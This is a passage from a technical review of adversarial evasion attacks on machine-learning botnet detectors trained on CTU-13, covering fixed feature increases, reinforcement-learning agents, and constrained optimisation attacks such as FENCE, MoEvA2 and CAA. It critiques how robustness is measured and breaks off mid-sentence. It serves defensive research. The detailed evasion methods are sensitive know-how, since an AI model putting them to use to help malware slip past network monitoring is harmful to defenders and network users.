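In Simonetto and colleagues' benchmark, adversarial training raised TabNet's accuracy from 79.7% to 98.4% on the patients who died in a hospital dataset. The model may have become much better, or it may predict death for nearly everyone, and this figure alone isn't enough to tell which. The benchmark also reports precision, but in an appendix.

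The area under the ROC curve (AUC) takes benign samples into account. Chernikova and Oprea calculated it for 407 malicious examples under attack and 407 unaltered benign ones. It fell from 0.98 without an attack to 0.93 at a distance of 8, 0.77 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. An AUC of 0.12 means that a random benign example scores higher than a random malicious one 88% of the time, so lowering the alert threshold would not fix the detector.

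Accuracy across many classes is harder to interpret as a measure of evasion. Raj and colleagues sorted traffic into 12 classes and altered benign flows as well as malicious ones. If the model mistakes one kind of scan for another, its accuracy falls, but the operator still gets an alert. At the smallest budget, the forest's accuracy was 26.8%, almost exactly what a detector would score by labelling everything benign, since 26.9% of the test flows were benign. Yet they also write that the forest essentially failed to classify benign traffic correctly. Their overall figures don't show how many attacks went unnoticed.

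None of these measures shows whether an infected machine escapes detection. The 407 malicious examples are short time windows from CTU-13's scenario 2, which has a single infected machine. The detector recognised 397 of these windows before the attack. At Chernikova and Oprea's best success rate, 99%, about four of those 397 would still raise an alert, all for the same machine.

An analyst might still miss those four alerts. The test set also has about 54,600 benign windows, so a hypothetical false positive rate of 0.2% would produce roughly 110 false alerts. García and colleagues scored detectors per machine in 2014, but the evasion experiments on these aggregated features count windows.

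### What a credible test of a defence looks like

A test with one attack can prove that a detector is vulnerable, but not that it is robust. The robust accuracy measured in the test is an upper limit on the detector's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on samples where this one failed. Researchers can tighten the limit by running several different attacks and counting a sample as evaded if any of them succeeds.

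Evasion tests should use different kinds of attack. On CTU-13, where the gradient attacks of Simonetto and colleagues had failed, a search that used only the models' scores reduced TabNet's detection rate from 96.1% to zero. This contradicts Raj and colleagues' claim that a model which withstands white-box attacks will necessarily resist weaker black-box ones. The claim holds only if the white-box attack finds every valid adversarial example, and the gradient attacks on CTU-13 missed some.

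Dyrmishi and colleagues reported robust accuracies of 100% for all three botnet families after adversarial training, but they tested the trained detectors only against FENCE. The result is good evidence that the training protects against FENCE, but weak evidence about other attacks.

The search also has to run long enough. Researchers can check this by increasing the effort until the result stops changing. In the 2021 experiment, it barely changed between 500 and 1,000 rounds. Simonetto and colleagues' benchmark uses 100 rounds by default and lists a robust accuracy of 94.1% for RLN on CTU-13, although the same team had reduced that accuracy to zero with 1,000 rounds.

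Two other networks, TabTransformer and STG, still detected about 95% of botnet samples after 1,000 rounds, but with a distance limit of 0.5. The team raised the limit and the number of rounds only in separate tests, whereas the successful 2021 attack combined a limit of 4 with 1,000 rounds.

If robust accuracy rises with the distance limit, that is a warning sign that the attack is missing examples. Every example within a small limit is also within a larger one, so a perfect attack would do at least as well at the larger limit. On loan applications, however, TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose from 2.2% at a limit of 1 to 7.1% at a limit of 5, evidently because the search got worse at finding examples that were still within the limit.

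Most importantly, the test has to include an adaptive attacker, who knows what the defender has done and changes the attack to get around it. Simonetto and colleagues, citing 2020 work by Florian Tramèr and others, write that every defence except adversarial training has failed against such attackers. That is a sweeping claim, and past failures don't prove that the next defence will fail, but they are a good reason to distrust any defence tested only against attacks designed before it existed.

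When Simonetto and colleagues tested a defence that adds extra features to the model, they assumed that the attacker knew those features and their constraints. They also gave the attack four times the distance limit they had used to train the defence, a margin they attribute to 2019 guidelines by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. Without such a margin, the test might miss that a defence works only against changes of the size it was trained on.

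Raj and colleagues tested no defences and no adaptive attacks. They accept that an adaptive attacker could do more damage, but call the point irrelevant because their attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples". That admission undermines their advice on which models to deploy, since they based it on how the models handled those samples.

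## Small fixed increases and reinforcement learning against botnet detectors

The simplest published attack on CTU-13 detectors adds the same small amount to every malicious flow, such as two seconds and two bytes, without using gradients or a search. In 2019, increases like these cut the average detection rate of a set of random forests from 97% to 26%. A year later, the same research group used reinforcement learning to choose the increases for each flow, and the altered flows evaded the forests almost every time. Both experiments edited flow records rather than traffic, and many of the edited records could not have come from real packets.

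### The fixed-step test

The test first appeared in *Evading botnet detectors based on flows and random forest with adversarial samples* (Apruzzese and Colajanni, 2018), and Apruzzese and colleagues reused its design in 2019. Their attacker controls an infected machine but can't interact with the detector and doesn't know its algorithm or features. The attacker could still make the bot pause briefly or pad its messages with junk data without changing what the malware does.

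The researchers imitated this by raising four features: duration, bytes sent, bytes received and number of packets. Four features can be combined in 15 ways, from one feature alone to all four together. Each combination was tested at nine sizes of increase, four of which are shown here:

| Step | Duration | Bytes sent | Bytes received | Packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 s | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +5 s | +8 | +8 | +5 |
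| 6 | +30 s | +128 | +128 | +20 |
| 9 | +120 s | +1,024 | +1,024 | +100 |

With six malware families, that makes 15 × 9 × 6 = 810 altered test sets. The researchers used only flows held out from training and applied the same increase to every flow in a set.

They call the exact values arbitrary. They stopped at step 9 because larger changes might alert other defences, and because a flow exporter may not allow flows to grow by more than 120 seconds. The second reason doesn't fit CTU-13 well, since some flows in its first scenario last an hour.

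### One flow, recomputed

Suppose a bot's flow lasts 0.1 seconds and has four packets, with 180 bytes sent and 120 received. (The numbers are invented.) The attack adds two seconds and two sent bytes:

| Feature | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.1 s | 2.1 s |
| Bytes sent | 180 | 182 |
| Bytes received | 120 | 120 |
| Packets | 4 | 4 |
| Total bytes | 300 | 302 |
| Bytes per second | 3,000 | 143.8 |
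| Bytes per packet | 75 | 75.5 |
| Packets per second | 40 | 1.9 |
| Sent-to-received ratio | 1.50 | 1.52 |

The attacker's changes to two features altered seven of the nine values. If the researchers had kept the old rate of 3,000 bytes per second, the record would have implied 6,300 bytes in 2.1 seconds while listing only 302, which no flow exporter could produce. Keeping the old values would also have spoiled the test, because both rates fell by 95% and many of a forest's splits may use them. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore recalculated the dependent features after every increase, which the image attacks described earlier don't do.

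### How far detection fell

The forests detected an average of 96.8% of malicious flows before any change and 25.7% across the altered sets. The average for each step ranged from 45% down to 11%, and larger steps tended to reduce detection more. A forest hardened by a method called distillation did better on the same altered sets.

Increasing duration, bytes sent and bytes received together reduced the detection rate to below 15%. Apruzzese and colleagues also report that the forest relied heavily on bytes received.

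The group repeated the test with five steps in *Deep Reinforcement Adversarial Learning against Botnet Evasion Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2020). The new forests detected 32.7% of the altered CTU-13 flows. For increases between those steps, such as 1.5 or 3.5 seconds, they detected 25.3%.

Other detectors caught more of the altered flows. On BOTNET2014, a dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, forests still detected 67.9% of flows altered with the original five steps. A Wide and Deep neural network detected 51.4% on CTU-13. The collapse is therefore partly due to the combination of forests and CTU-13.

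### Why a small increase can defeat a forest

This can happen because the trees in a forest use hard cut-offs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bot's flows always contain 186 bytes and the most similar benign flows contain 188. Many trees will put their cut-off halfway between, at 187. One extra byte leaves the flow on the malicious side, but two extra bytes move it to the benign side in all of those trees. If 60 of 100 trees change their vote, a score of 0.95 falls to 0.35.

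Such narrow cut-offs are likely because bots send many nearly identical flows. When a random split puts near-copies of a flow in both the training and the test set, as with Menti, a forest can score very well by learning the bot's exact values. That would explain the high scores on unmodified flows and the sharp drop after a slight change, although the researchers didn't test this.

The increases are also large relative to many of CTU-13's flows, which are very short. One extra second makes the median flow in the first scenario about 1,000 times as long and divides its packet and byte rates by the same factor. It makes almost no difference to a ten-minute flow.

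In 2019, Apruzzese and colleagues blamed training labels that force every flow to be either fully malicious or fully benign. In 2020, they pointed to the features. The five most important features for the CTU-13 forests were bytes per second, total bytes, destination port type, packets per second and bytes per packet. All but the port type change when an attacker alters a flow's duration, byte count or packet count.

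### An agent that chooses the changes

The fixed steps treat every flow alike, but in the 2020 study a reinforcement-learning agent looked at each flow and chose what to change. Sewak, Sahay and Rathore (2022) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity Threat Detection and Protection* that such an agent tries actions and gradually learns which ones lead to the greatest total reward, without being shown correct answers.

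*DReLAB* (Venturi, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper, gives the details. The agent observes the flow's features and chooses from eight actions, each of which adds one or two units to one of the same four features. A program then updates the dependent features and passes the altered flow to the detector. If the detector labels the flow benign, the agent earns a reward of 10 and the attempt ends. Otherwise the agent earns nothing and changes the flow again, up to 80 times.

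The agent is a small neural network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward it can expect after taking action $a$ on a flow in state $s$. The researchers tried two ways of training it. The first, a double deep Q-network, moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \, Q_2\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s', a')\big)$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the altered flow. One network, $Q_1$, picks the best next action, and a second, $Q_2$, estimates what that action is worth. Using a single network for both jobs tends to produce estimates that are too high. The second method, Deep Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one, which makes it more cautious.

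The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With an illustrative value of 0.9, evading on the first try is worth 10 and evading on the fifth is worth about 6.6, so the agent learns to prefer quick evasions. The reward doesn't measure whether the altered flow is realistic, so the limits on the actions and the updates to dependent features must keep it realistic.

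### What the agents achieved

Each agent trained against a forest built for one botnet family and then attacked that same forest. These are the double Q-network's results on CTU-13:

| Family | Evaded on first try | Evaded within 5 tries | Average tries, with up to 80 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 73.3% | 89.7% | 4.7 |
| Rbot | 86.2% | 99.7% | 1.3 |
| Virut | 93.3% | 96.6% | 2.4 |
| Menti | 58.6% | 98.1% | 1.6 |
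| Murlo | 7.9% | 99.3% | 2.2 |
| Weighted average | 80.4% | 93.4% | 2.4 |

With 80 tries, the agent evaded the forests with 99% of flows. Deep Sarsa reached 98%.

A single change of one or two units hid four flows out of five, which shows how fragile these forests were. It is weaker evidence of how much the agent learned, because Apruzzese and colleagues didn't report results for a program that picked among the eight actions at random, which might also have done well. They compared the agents with their older fixed-step attack, which they say evaded detection 35% of the time on CTU-13, though that figure may come from different detectors. Against the forests in the 2020 study, the fixed steps evaded detection about 67% of the time, so the agents' advantage is smaller than the comparison suggests.

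The same agents did much worse on the first try against most of the other detectors:

| Detector | First try | Within 5 tries | Within 80 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, CTU-13 | 80.4% | 93.4% | 99% |
| Wide and Deep, CTU-13 | 19.5% | 25.4% | 91% |
| Forest, BOTNET2014 | 15.1% | 40.5% | 96% |
| Wide and Deep, BOTNET2014 | 56.4% | 90.3% | 98% |

The researchers use the first-try figures to represent an attacker who can't see the detector's output. For the forests, this favours the attacker, because the agent had already trained against the model it attacked. The 19.5% for the neural network on CTU-13 is closer to a real test of transfer, since that agent had trained only against forests. Deep Sarsa reached 50.2% on the same test, so the result depends a lot on how the agent was trained.

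The results with 80 tries allowed depend on the attacker getting feedback after every attempt. On a live network, searching this way could raise more alerts than sending the flow unaltered, which would have raised only one. An average of 2.4 tries means about 1.4 failures, each of which could raise an alert. Searching makes sense for an attacker who has a private copy of the detector or can reuse one successful change many times. It also makes sense for a defender collecting training examples, which is why the researchers allowed so many tries.

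### The DReLAB dataset

Venturi and colleagues published the evading flows as DReLAB in December 2020 so that other researchers could test detectors without building their own attack. DReLAB covers CTU-13, BOTNET2014 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The files are sorted by original dataset, detector, agent and botnet family. Each evading flow comes with the number of changes it needed, and DReLAB also includes the unaltered malicious and benign flows.

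The double Q-network's files contain 121,753 flows that evade the CTU-13 forests. They include altered versions of all 1,106 Murlo flows. The forest in the 2020 study had trained on the originals of 829 of these, which evidently didn't help it detect the altered versions.

The collection covers less of CTU-13 than its size suggests. Venturi and colleagues kept only TCP flows, removed extreme values and left out the Sogou and NSIS.ay families. The 2020 study lists 143,884 malicious flows for the remaining five families, about a third of the 441,675 in the full dataset, although Venturi and colleagues write that the TCP filter keeps most of the traffic. Rbot lost about four-fifths of its flows, presumably including much of its flood traffic.

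Some file sizes are also hard to reconcile with the published success rates. The double Q-network reportedly evaded the Wide and Deep detector with 80% of Virut flows, but the matching file has 15,146 flows, or 47% of the 32,347 available. Calculating success rates from DReLAB requires knowing which flows the agents started from.

DReLAB also contains only flows that evaded the original detectors. Those detectors would miss every flow in their own files, so a new detector can easily look like an improvement. Its score measures whether it resists changes chosen to fool the original detectors, but an attacker who adapted to the new detector might choose different changes.

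### Could a bot produce these flows?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker could add short delays and junk data with small changes to the malware's source code, and that malware that rewrites itself already works in a similar way. They kept the agent's actions to one or two units so that the changes would remain feasible. The argument is sensible for the duration and the bytes sent, but weaker for the other two features.

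An attacker can increase the bytes a bot receives only if the attacker's own server is replying. But the researchers altered all the malicious flows, including those in which a bot sent spam through a stranger's mail server. Some flows get no reply, such as a sample in the 2020 paper with four packets, 264 bytes sent and none received. Adding a received byte would make that flow two-way, but neither study describes updating its direction or connection state to match.

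A more basic problem is that the fixed-step test adds too few bytes for the packets it adds. The sample flow's 264 bytes come to exactly 66 per packet, about the size of a TCP packet with no content, so the byte counts evidently include packet headers, which take at least 40 bytes per TCP packet. The test adds at most about 20 bytes for each added packet, and some combinations add packets with no bytes at all. To produce such a record, the bot would have to send less content elsewhere in the flow as well as more packets. The agents can make the same mistake whenever they add a packet without adding enough bytes.

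Eight of the 15 combinations raise the packet count, and eight raise the bytes received. Only three raise neither: duration alone, bytes sent alone, and the two together. Even these fail for a flow with a single packet, which has no duration to extend.

The combination that pushed detection below 15% added no packets, so the header problem can't explain that drop. A real bot could plausibly produce many of those flows in command traffic, where the attacker controls both ends. But the averages over all 810 sets mix feasible changes with impossible ones, and Apruzzese and colleagues don't report the two separately.

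The group took a stricter view in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022), which rates published attacks by the powers they give the attacker. They write that changing real traffic is more realistic than changing features, and that researchers who edit features must check that the result is possible and still malicious. They class their own attacks as feature edits. They report that the fixed-step studies made those checks, which is hard to reconcile with the packet headers, and that the reinforcement-learning study did not.

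An agent can also modify packets. In 2019, Wu and colleagues used one that added redundant data to the packets of CTU-13 bots, so the flows changed because the traffic did. Apruzzese and colleagues gave its success rate as 41% after an average of four queries, but in their 2022 review they gave it as almost 80% with dozens of queries. At either rate, it was less successful than the agents that edited flow records directly, though differences between the detectors may explain part of the gap.

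Random forests have remained easy to fool in later work. In *Evading Botnet Detection*, Geiginger and Zseby (2024) evaded a random forest and another common type of classifier by changing selected flow features, even though both models used only features available in encrypted traffic. Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a random forest on other data, and it also failed after tiny shifts in its input.

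## Optimisation attacks that obey the feature constraints

The fixed increases and the reinforcement-learning agents changed at most four features of a single flow. A detector that summarises everything a machine did in a time window gives an attacker hundreds of features to change, and most of them depend on others. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers published four attacks that use optimisation to choose the changes and that take the feature constraints into account. All four have results on the aggregated version of CTU-13:

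| Attack | Published | How it handles the constraints | Result on CTU-13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FENCE | 2019 | Changes linked features together | Evaded a neural network with 99% of examples |
| C-PGD | 2021 | Penalises broken rules | Found no valid example that evaded a neural network |
| MoEvA2 | 2021 | Breeds many candidates and keeps the most promising | Evaded a neural network with 100% of examples, and a random forest with 5.41% |
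| CAA | 2024 | Runs an improved version of C-PGD, then MoEvA2 | Cut one network's detection rate to zero and left two others unchanged |

FENCE and C-PGD both follow the network's gradient, but FENCE nearly always succeeded and C-PGD never did. The most likely reason is that they handle the constraints differently.

### FENCE: moving linked features together

Chernikova and Oprea built FENCE around groups of features that have to change together, which they call families. In the aggregated CTU-13 data, each port's features form a family. The attack tries to minimise $Z_1$, the network's raw score for the malicious label:

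$$\min_\delta \; Z_1(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le d_{max} \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \in F$$

Here $d_{max}$ is the distance limit and $F$ is the set of vectors that real data could produce. The attack runs in a loop:

1. It calculates the gradient for every feature that the attacker can change and selects the feature with the largest one.
2. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack changes the family's representative feature and recalculates the others to match. Otherwise it changes only the selected feature.
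3. If a change to a family takes the vector too far from the original, the attack halves the change until the vector is within the limit.
4. It stops if the network now labels the vector benign. If not, it starts again with the remaining features.

On the aggregated CTU-13 data, the attack changes a feature family by adding connections on one port. The representative feature is the number of packets in each added connection. The attack also uses the gradient to guide the number of bytes and the duration, but keeps both within a range that fits the packet count. It then updates the port's totals, minimums and maximums.

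Suppose a bot made two connections on port 443 in one time window, and the attack adds three more, each with 10 packets and 8,000 bytes. (The numbers are invented.)

| Feature for port 443 | Original | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| TCP connections | 2 | 5 |
| Total packets sent | 12 | 42 |
| Total bytes sent | 3,000 | 27,000 |
| Minimum bytes per connection | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Maximum bytes per connection | 2,000 | 8,000 |

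An attack that changed only the total bytes could leave a record of two connections that sent 27,000 bytes in total, although neither sent more than 2,000. FENCE never produces such a record, because every change it makes corresponds to some set of added connections. Chernikova and Oprea also argue that adding connections doesn't change the bot's existing traffic, so the malware still works.

FENCE was tested on scenario 2 of CTU-13, against a neural network trained on scenarios 1 and 9. All three scenarios contain the Neris bot. The attack reached a 99% success rate at an L2 distance of 16.

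The attack changed at most three ports per example on average, and only one at distances above 12. Chernikova and Oprea explain that a larger distance limit allows a big change to a single port, which is enough to cross the classifier's decision boundary. The attack most often changed ports 443 and 80, which carry web traffic. Neris sends its spam through port 25, so FENCE apparently worked by adding web traffic until the whole window looked benign, with the spam still in it.

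In their tests on malicious web domains, Chernikova and Oprea also found that neural networks trained on more imbalanced data were easier to evade. Their CTU-13 data had about 50 benign examples for every malicious one, so imbalance may have helped that attack too, but they didn't vary the ratio to check.

### Does FENCE's published example add up?

The paper prints one successful example, made at a distance of 14. It adds 12 TCP connections on port 443 and shows the log record for one of them:

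| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Duration | 432.47 s |
| Bytes sent | 112,404 |
| Packets sent | 87 |
| Bytes and packets received | 0 |
| State | OTH |

The sizes are consistent, since 87 packets at the stated 1,292 bytes each total exactly 112,404 bytes. Each packet is below the 1,500-byte limit, even with room for headers. The packets would be about five seconds apart on average, frequent enough to keep Zeek from closing the connection after 30 idle seconds. The 87 packets must belong to each connection, not to all 12 together, because 87 doesn't divide evenly by 12.

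The record shows no packets in return, which is harder to explain. Over TCP, a computer normally sends data only after the other side has answered its request to connect, and the other side then acknowledges the data it receives. The paper does print a genuine CTU-13 record with no replies, also with the state OTH, in which a machine sent 110 packets. Zeek uses that state when it hasn't seen a connection begin. But a bot that opened 12 ordinary connections to its owner's server would receive acknowledgements, which would change the received-packet features that FENCE had treated as fixed.

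The connections also last more than seven minutes, while the features cover a window of a minute or less, so the calculation must assign each connection's full duration and size to one window. A detector that divided long connections between windows would compute quite different feature values.

The example therefore obeys Chernikova and Oprea's numerical rules, but they didn't send the traffic to see what a monitor would record.

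### C-PGD: subtracting a penalty for broken rules

FENCE requires someone to write update functions for each new kind of data. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues wanted attacks that needed only a list of rules, so they converted each rule into a penalty that is zero when a vector obeys the rule and grows as the violation gets worse:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\, a-b)$ |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b \rvert$ |
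| Both of two rules | Sum of their penalties |
| Either of two rules | Smaller of their penalties |
| $a$ is one of several listed values | Distance to the nearest listed value |

For example, if 10 packets can hold at most 15,000 bytes and a vector lists 15,500, the penalty is 500.

C-PGD, short for constrained projected gradient descent, subtracts all the penalties from the loss that plain PGD maximises:

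$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x+\delta,\, \omega_i)$$

The first term is high when the model $h$ gets the label $y$ wrong, and each $\omega_i$ is one rule. At every step, the attack moves the changeable features in the direction that raises the whole expression. The gradient includes only the convex penalties, and a repair function corrects the features involved in the other rules. If the vector is then outside the distance limit, the attack moves it back within the limit.

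The method had modest success on loan applications and none on CTU-13:

| Dataset | Relations between features | Valid | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 10 | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.85% |
| CTU-13 | 360 | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |

Plain PGD fooled the same CTU-13 network every time, but never with a valid example. Adding the penalties made the attack much worse at fooling the network, and it still produced no valid examples. Raising the number of steps from 500 to 2,000 made no difference on CTU-13.

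Simonetto and colleagues blame the number of penalties. Each of the 360 adds a gradient, and these gradients can point in different or even opposite directions. In an invented example, a vector has 10 packets, 15,500 bytes in total, and 16,000 bytes in its largest connection. The packet-size rule pushes the total down towards 15,000, while the rule that the total can't be smaller than the largest connection pushes it up towards 16,000. If the two penalties have equal weights, their effects on the total cancel.

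The attack could still escape by adding a packet or shrinking the largest connection. But those features appear in other rules too, and the formula's first term also pushes them towards values that fool the detector. The attack sometimes succeeded with 10 relations but never with 360.

### MoEvA2: breeding candidates

MoEvA2, from the same paper, avoids gradients altogether. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines and randomly alters them, and lets the best survive. For each malicious example, it tries to make three numbers small:

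- the detector's malicious score, which has to fall below the alert threshold
- the distance from the original, which has to stay within the limit
- the sum of the rule penalties, which has to reach zero

The population begins as copies of the original example. Random starting points worked less well in tests, presumably because the original already satisfies every constraint. In each round, the algorithm picks pairs of candidates and swaps stretches of features between them. It then randomly changes features the attacker can control, keeping each within its own range.

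To decide which candidates survive, MoEvA2 compares all three numbers instead of adding them up. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every number and better on at least one. Here are four invented candidates, for a detector with an alert threshold of 0.5 and a distance limit of 4:

| Candidate | Malicious score | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
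| B | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Candidate A dominates D, so D is discarded first. None of A, B and C dominates another. Only B is a successful attack. C breaks a rule but stays in the population, and combining it with B later might produce a valid candidate closer to the original than B. C-PGD follows a single path, so one bad step can make the attack fail, whereas a population can explore many paths at once.

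MoEvA2 fooled the CTU-13 neural network with valid examples every time, under the same distance limit as C-PGD. Such examples therefore existed within that limit, but C-PGD failed to find them.

"Valid" here means that an example obeyed the stated rules. As Simonetto and colleagues describe them, the rules forbid an attacker from reducing the number of connections but don't clearly forbid reducing the bytes sent in them. FENCE only adds traffic, whereas some of MoEvA2's examples might require the bot to send less than it needs to, which would be harder to do without disrupting the malware.

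### Why the random forest held up better

Because MoEvA2 needs only the detector's scores, it can also attack random forests. Its success rates there were much lower:

| Dataset | Success against a random forest |
|---|---|
| Loan applications | 41.51% |
| Malicious programs | 39.30% |
| Phishing addresses | 31.89% |
| CTU-13 | 5.41% |

On CTU-13, the search always found candidates that satisfied the constraints, but it rarely found any that the forest misclassified. A forest's score changes only when a feature crosses a cut-off, so most small changes don't show whether the search is getting closer to evasion. That probably explains part of the gap between the forest and the neural network. It also means a longer or differently designed search might do better, so the 5.41% result doesn't prove the forest is robust.

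This result contrasts with that of Apruzzese and colleagues, whose random forests' detection rate on CTU-13 fell sharply after fixed increases of a few seconds or bytes. Two differences may explain the contrast. First, their forests classified single flows. Adding one second greatly changes the duration of a typical short flow but barely affects a machine's total connection time over a time window. Second, the aggregated data came with separate recordings for training and testing, which makes it harder for a forest to rely on a bot's exact values. Nobody has tested these explanations by running both attacks on both kinds of forest. Still, the two results show that "random forests are easy to evade" is too broad a conclusion, even for CTU-13.

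### Why FENCE succeeded where C-PGD failed

FENCE starts from a valid vector and keeps it valid after every change, because it uses the gradient only to choose which port to change and by how much. C-PGD can change all 432 changeable features at every step. This usually takes the vector outside the valid region, and C-PGD then relies on the penalties to bring it back.

These attacks can be compared to two ways of finding the lowest point in a maze. One walker stays in the corridors and turns downhill at each junction. Another walks straight downhill, paying a fine for each wall crossed. If avoiding the fines would mean moving in hundreds of different directions, the second walker may end up inside a wall.

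FENCE requires someone to work out in advance which changes are possible and how each affects the other features. It also tries only a narrow set of changes, such as adding similar connections on a few ports, so a detector that withstood FENCE could still be vulnerable to other valid changes. MoEvA2 searches much more widely and requires only the feature constraints.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the teams attacked different networks, used different distance limits and wrote their rules differently. Simonetto and colleagues also didn't run FENCE on their own network. However, MoEvA2's success rules out the explanation that the C-PGD experiment left no valid way to fool the network.

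### CAPGD: a better gradient attack that still failed on CTU-13

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues tried to fix C-PGD. They suspected that it used a poor schedule of step sizes, ignored whether it was making progress, could get stuck among invalid vectors, and suffered from always starting at the original example. Their new attack, CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD), changes all of this:

- It begins with large steps and halves them when the loss stops improving reliably.
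- Each step carries over part of the previous one, which smooths the path.
- After each step, a repair operation recalculates any feature that a rule defines exactly in terms of others.
- The attack runs once from the original and once from a random point nearby.

The changes made the attack much stronger on some datasets. On loan applications, C-PGD left a network called RLN with 68.3% accuracy, while CAPGD reduced it to 0.2%. Across all the datasets and networks, CAPGD succeeded on every example where C-PGD or another gradient attack had succeeded, and on 6,597 more.

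On CTU-13, however, CAPGD never fooled any of the five networks. Removing its components one at a time didn't change this, and neither did running it for 100 steps instead of 10.

The repair operation may not suit the CTU-13 rules. It handles rules that set a feature's exact value, but the researchers' examples for CTU-13 are limits, such as a maximum packet size or a minimum number of connections. For limits, CAPGD still relies on penalties. Removing the repair operation clearly worsened the results only on loan applications, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

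### CAA: the gradient attack first, then the search

The team combined both methods in the constrained adaptive attack (CAA). It first runs CAPGD, which is fast, and then runs MoEvA2 on the examples where CAPGD failed. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version that also included C-PGD, but C-PGD added nothing once CAPGD had run.

The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, on CTU-13's botnet examples with an L2 limit of 0.5. The last four columns show CAA with increasing numbers of search rounds.

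| Network | No attack | CAPGD alone | 50 rounds | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CAPGD achieved nothing here, so all the successful attacks came from the search. RLN's accuracy hardly changed in the first 100 rounds, probably because the search was lowering the network's malicious scores without getting them below the threshold, where they would count as successes. The search had done the same on CTU-13 in a trial run in 2021.

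The figures also vary between runs because the search makes random changes. They varied by about six percentage points for RLN at 200 rounds and by almost five for VIME at 100 rounds.

BF\*, an older search method, treats possible changes as steps through a graph and follows the most promising ones. It also cut TabNet's accuracy, to 13.0%, but it took about five times as long as MoEvA2 and had almost no effect on the other four networks.

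Raising the distance limit from 0.5 to 5, with 100 rounds, reduced TabTransformer's accuracy to 86.5% but didn't affect STG. Both models may have learned something that is difficult to disguise, or they may give the search little guidance, and these tests don't show which.

CAA's main advantage over MoEvA2 is speed. On other data, it ran up to five times faster because CAPGD had already dealt with many of the examples. But on CTU-13, it took between 8% and 16% longer than MoEvA2 alone and got the same results.

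Other researchers have since used these attacks as tests. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies CAPGD and CAA to models pretrained to handle many different tables.

### Are constraints now standard?

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 restricted which features an attacker could change. Only 13 covered all three kinds of constraint it looked for: which features can change, what form and range their values can take, and how they relate to each other.

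*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) tested the HopSkipJump attack on flow records with and without feature constraints. The unconstrained attack set the connection state, which should be one of a few codes, to values as high as 247,739. The constrained version kept to plausible codes and took little extra time.

Some newer attacks use generative models, which learn what real data look like and produce similar examples. In 2026, Kumar and colleagues used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data step by step, and enforced explicit network constraints. These constraints matter because, according to the 2025 review, generative models for tabular data often handle complicated relations between features poorly.

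Another diffusion method, from *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), fooled a credit-scoring network about as often as existing constrained attacks, and the total size of its constraint violations was much smaller. This total can fall without producing more usable examples, because even a small violation makes an example invalid. The test involved six relations between features, far fewer than the 360 in CTU-13.

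### Learning the constraints from data

All four attacks on CTU-13 use rules written by people. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes CaFA, an attack that instead extracts rules from the data by looking for combinations of values that shouldn't occur together in one record. For flows, one such rule might be that no UDP flow has a connection state that exists only in TCP. CaFA first alters an example with a version of PGD adapted to different types of feature. It then uses a logic solver to check the example against the rules and adjusts the features that break them.

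In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) learn linear relations instead. They look for weights $c$ such that the weighted sum $x^\top c$ is close to zero for every normal example $x$. For example, if total bytes always equal outgoing plus incoming bytes, weights of 1, −1 and −1 give a sum of zero. An altered example must keep its sum less than one standard deviation above the average for normal data.

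Learning the rules from data is convenient when nobody knows them all, as in the water-treatment plants among the researchers' test cases. But the learned rule is looser than it appears. The researchers suggest adding several relations into one, so an error in one can cancel an error in another. The limit also applies in only one direction, so a sum far below zero would pass. The rule can also reject genuine data. If the sums followed a bell curve, about 16% of normal examples would exceed the limit.

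Learned rules reflect the behaviour in the recordings as well as the laws of the network, so relations that hold for normal traffic may not hold for an attack, even before anyone alters it. Nishad and colleagues used learned rules for medical devices and for water treatment and distribution, but relied on known rules for their general intrusion dataset. They didn't test on CTU-13.

Their attack deals with conflicting penalties differently from C-PGD. For a single example, it solves

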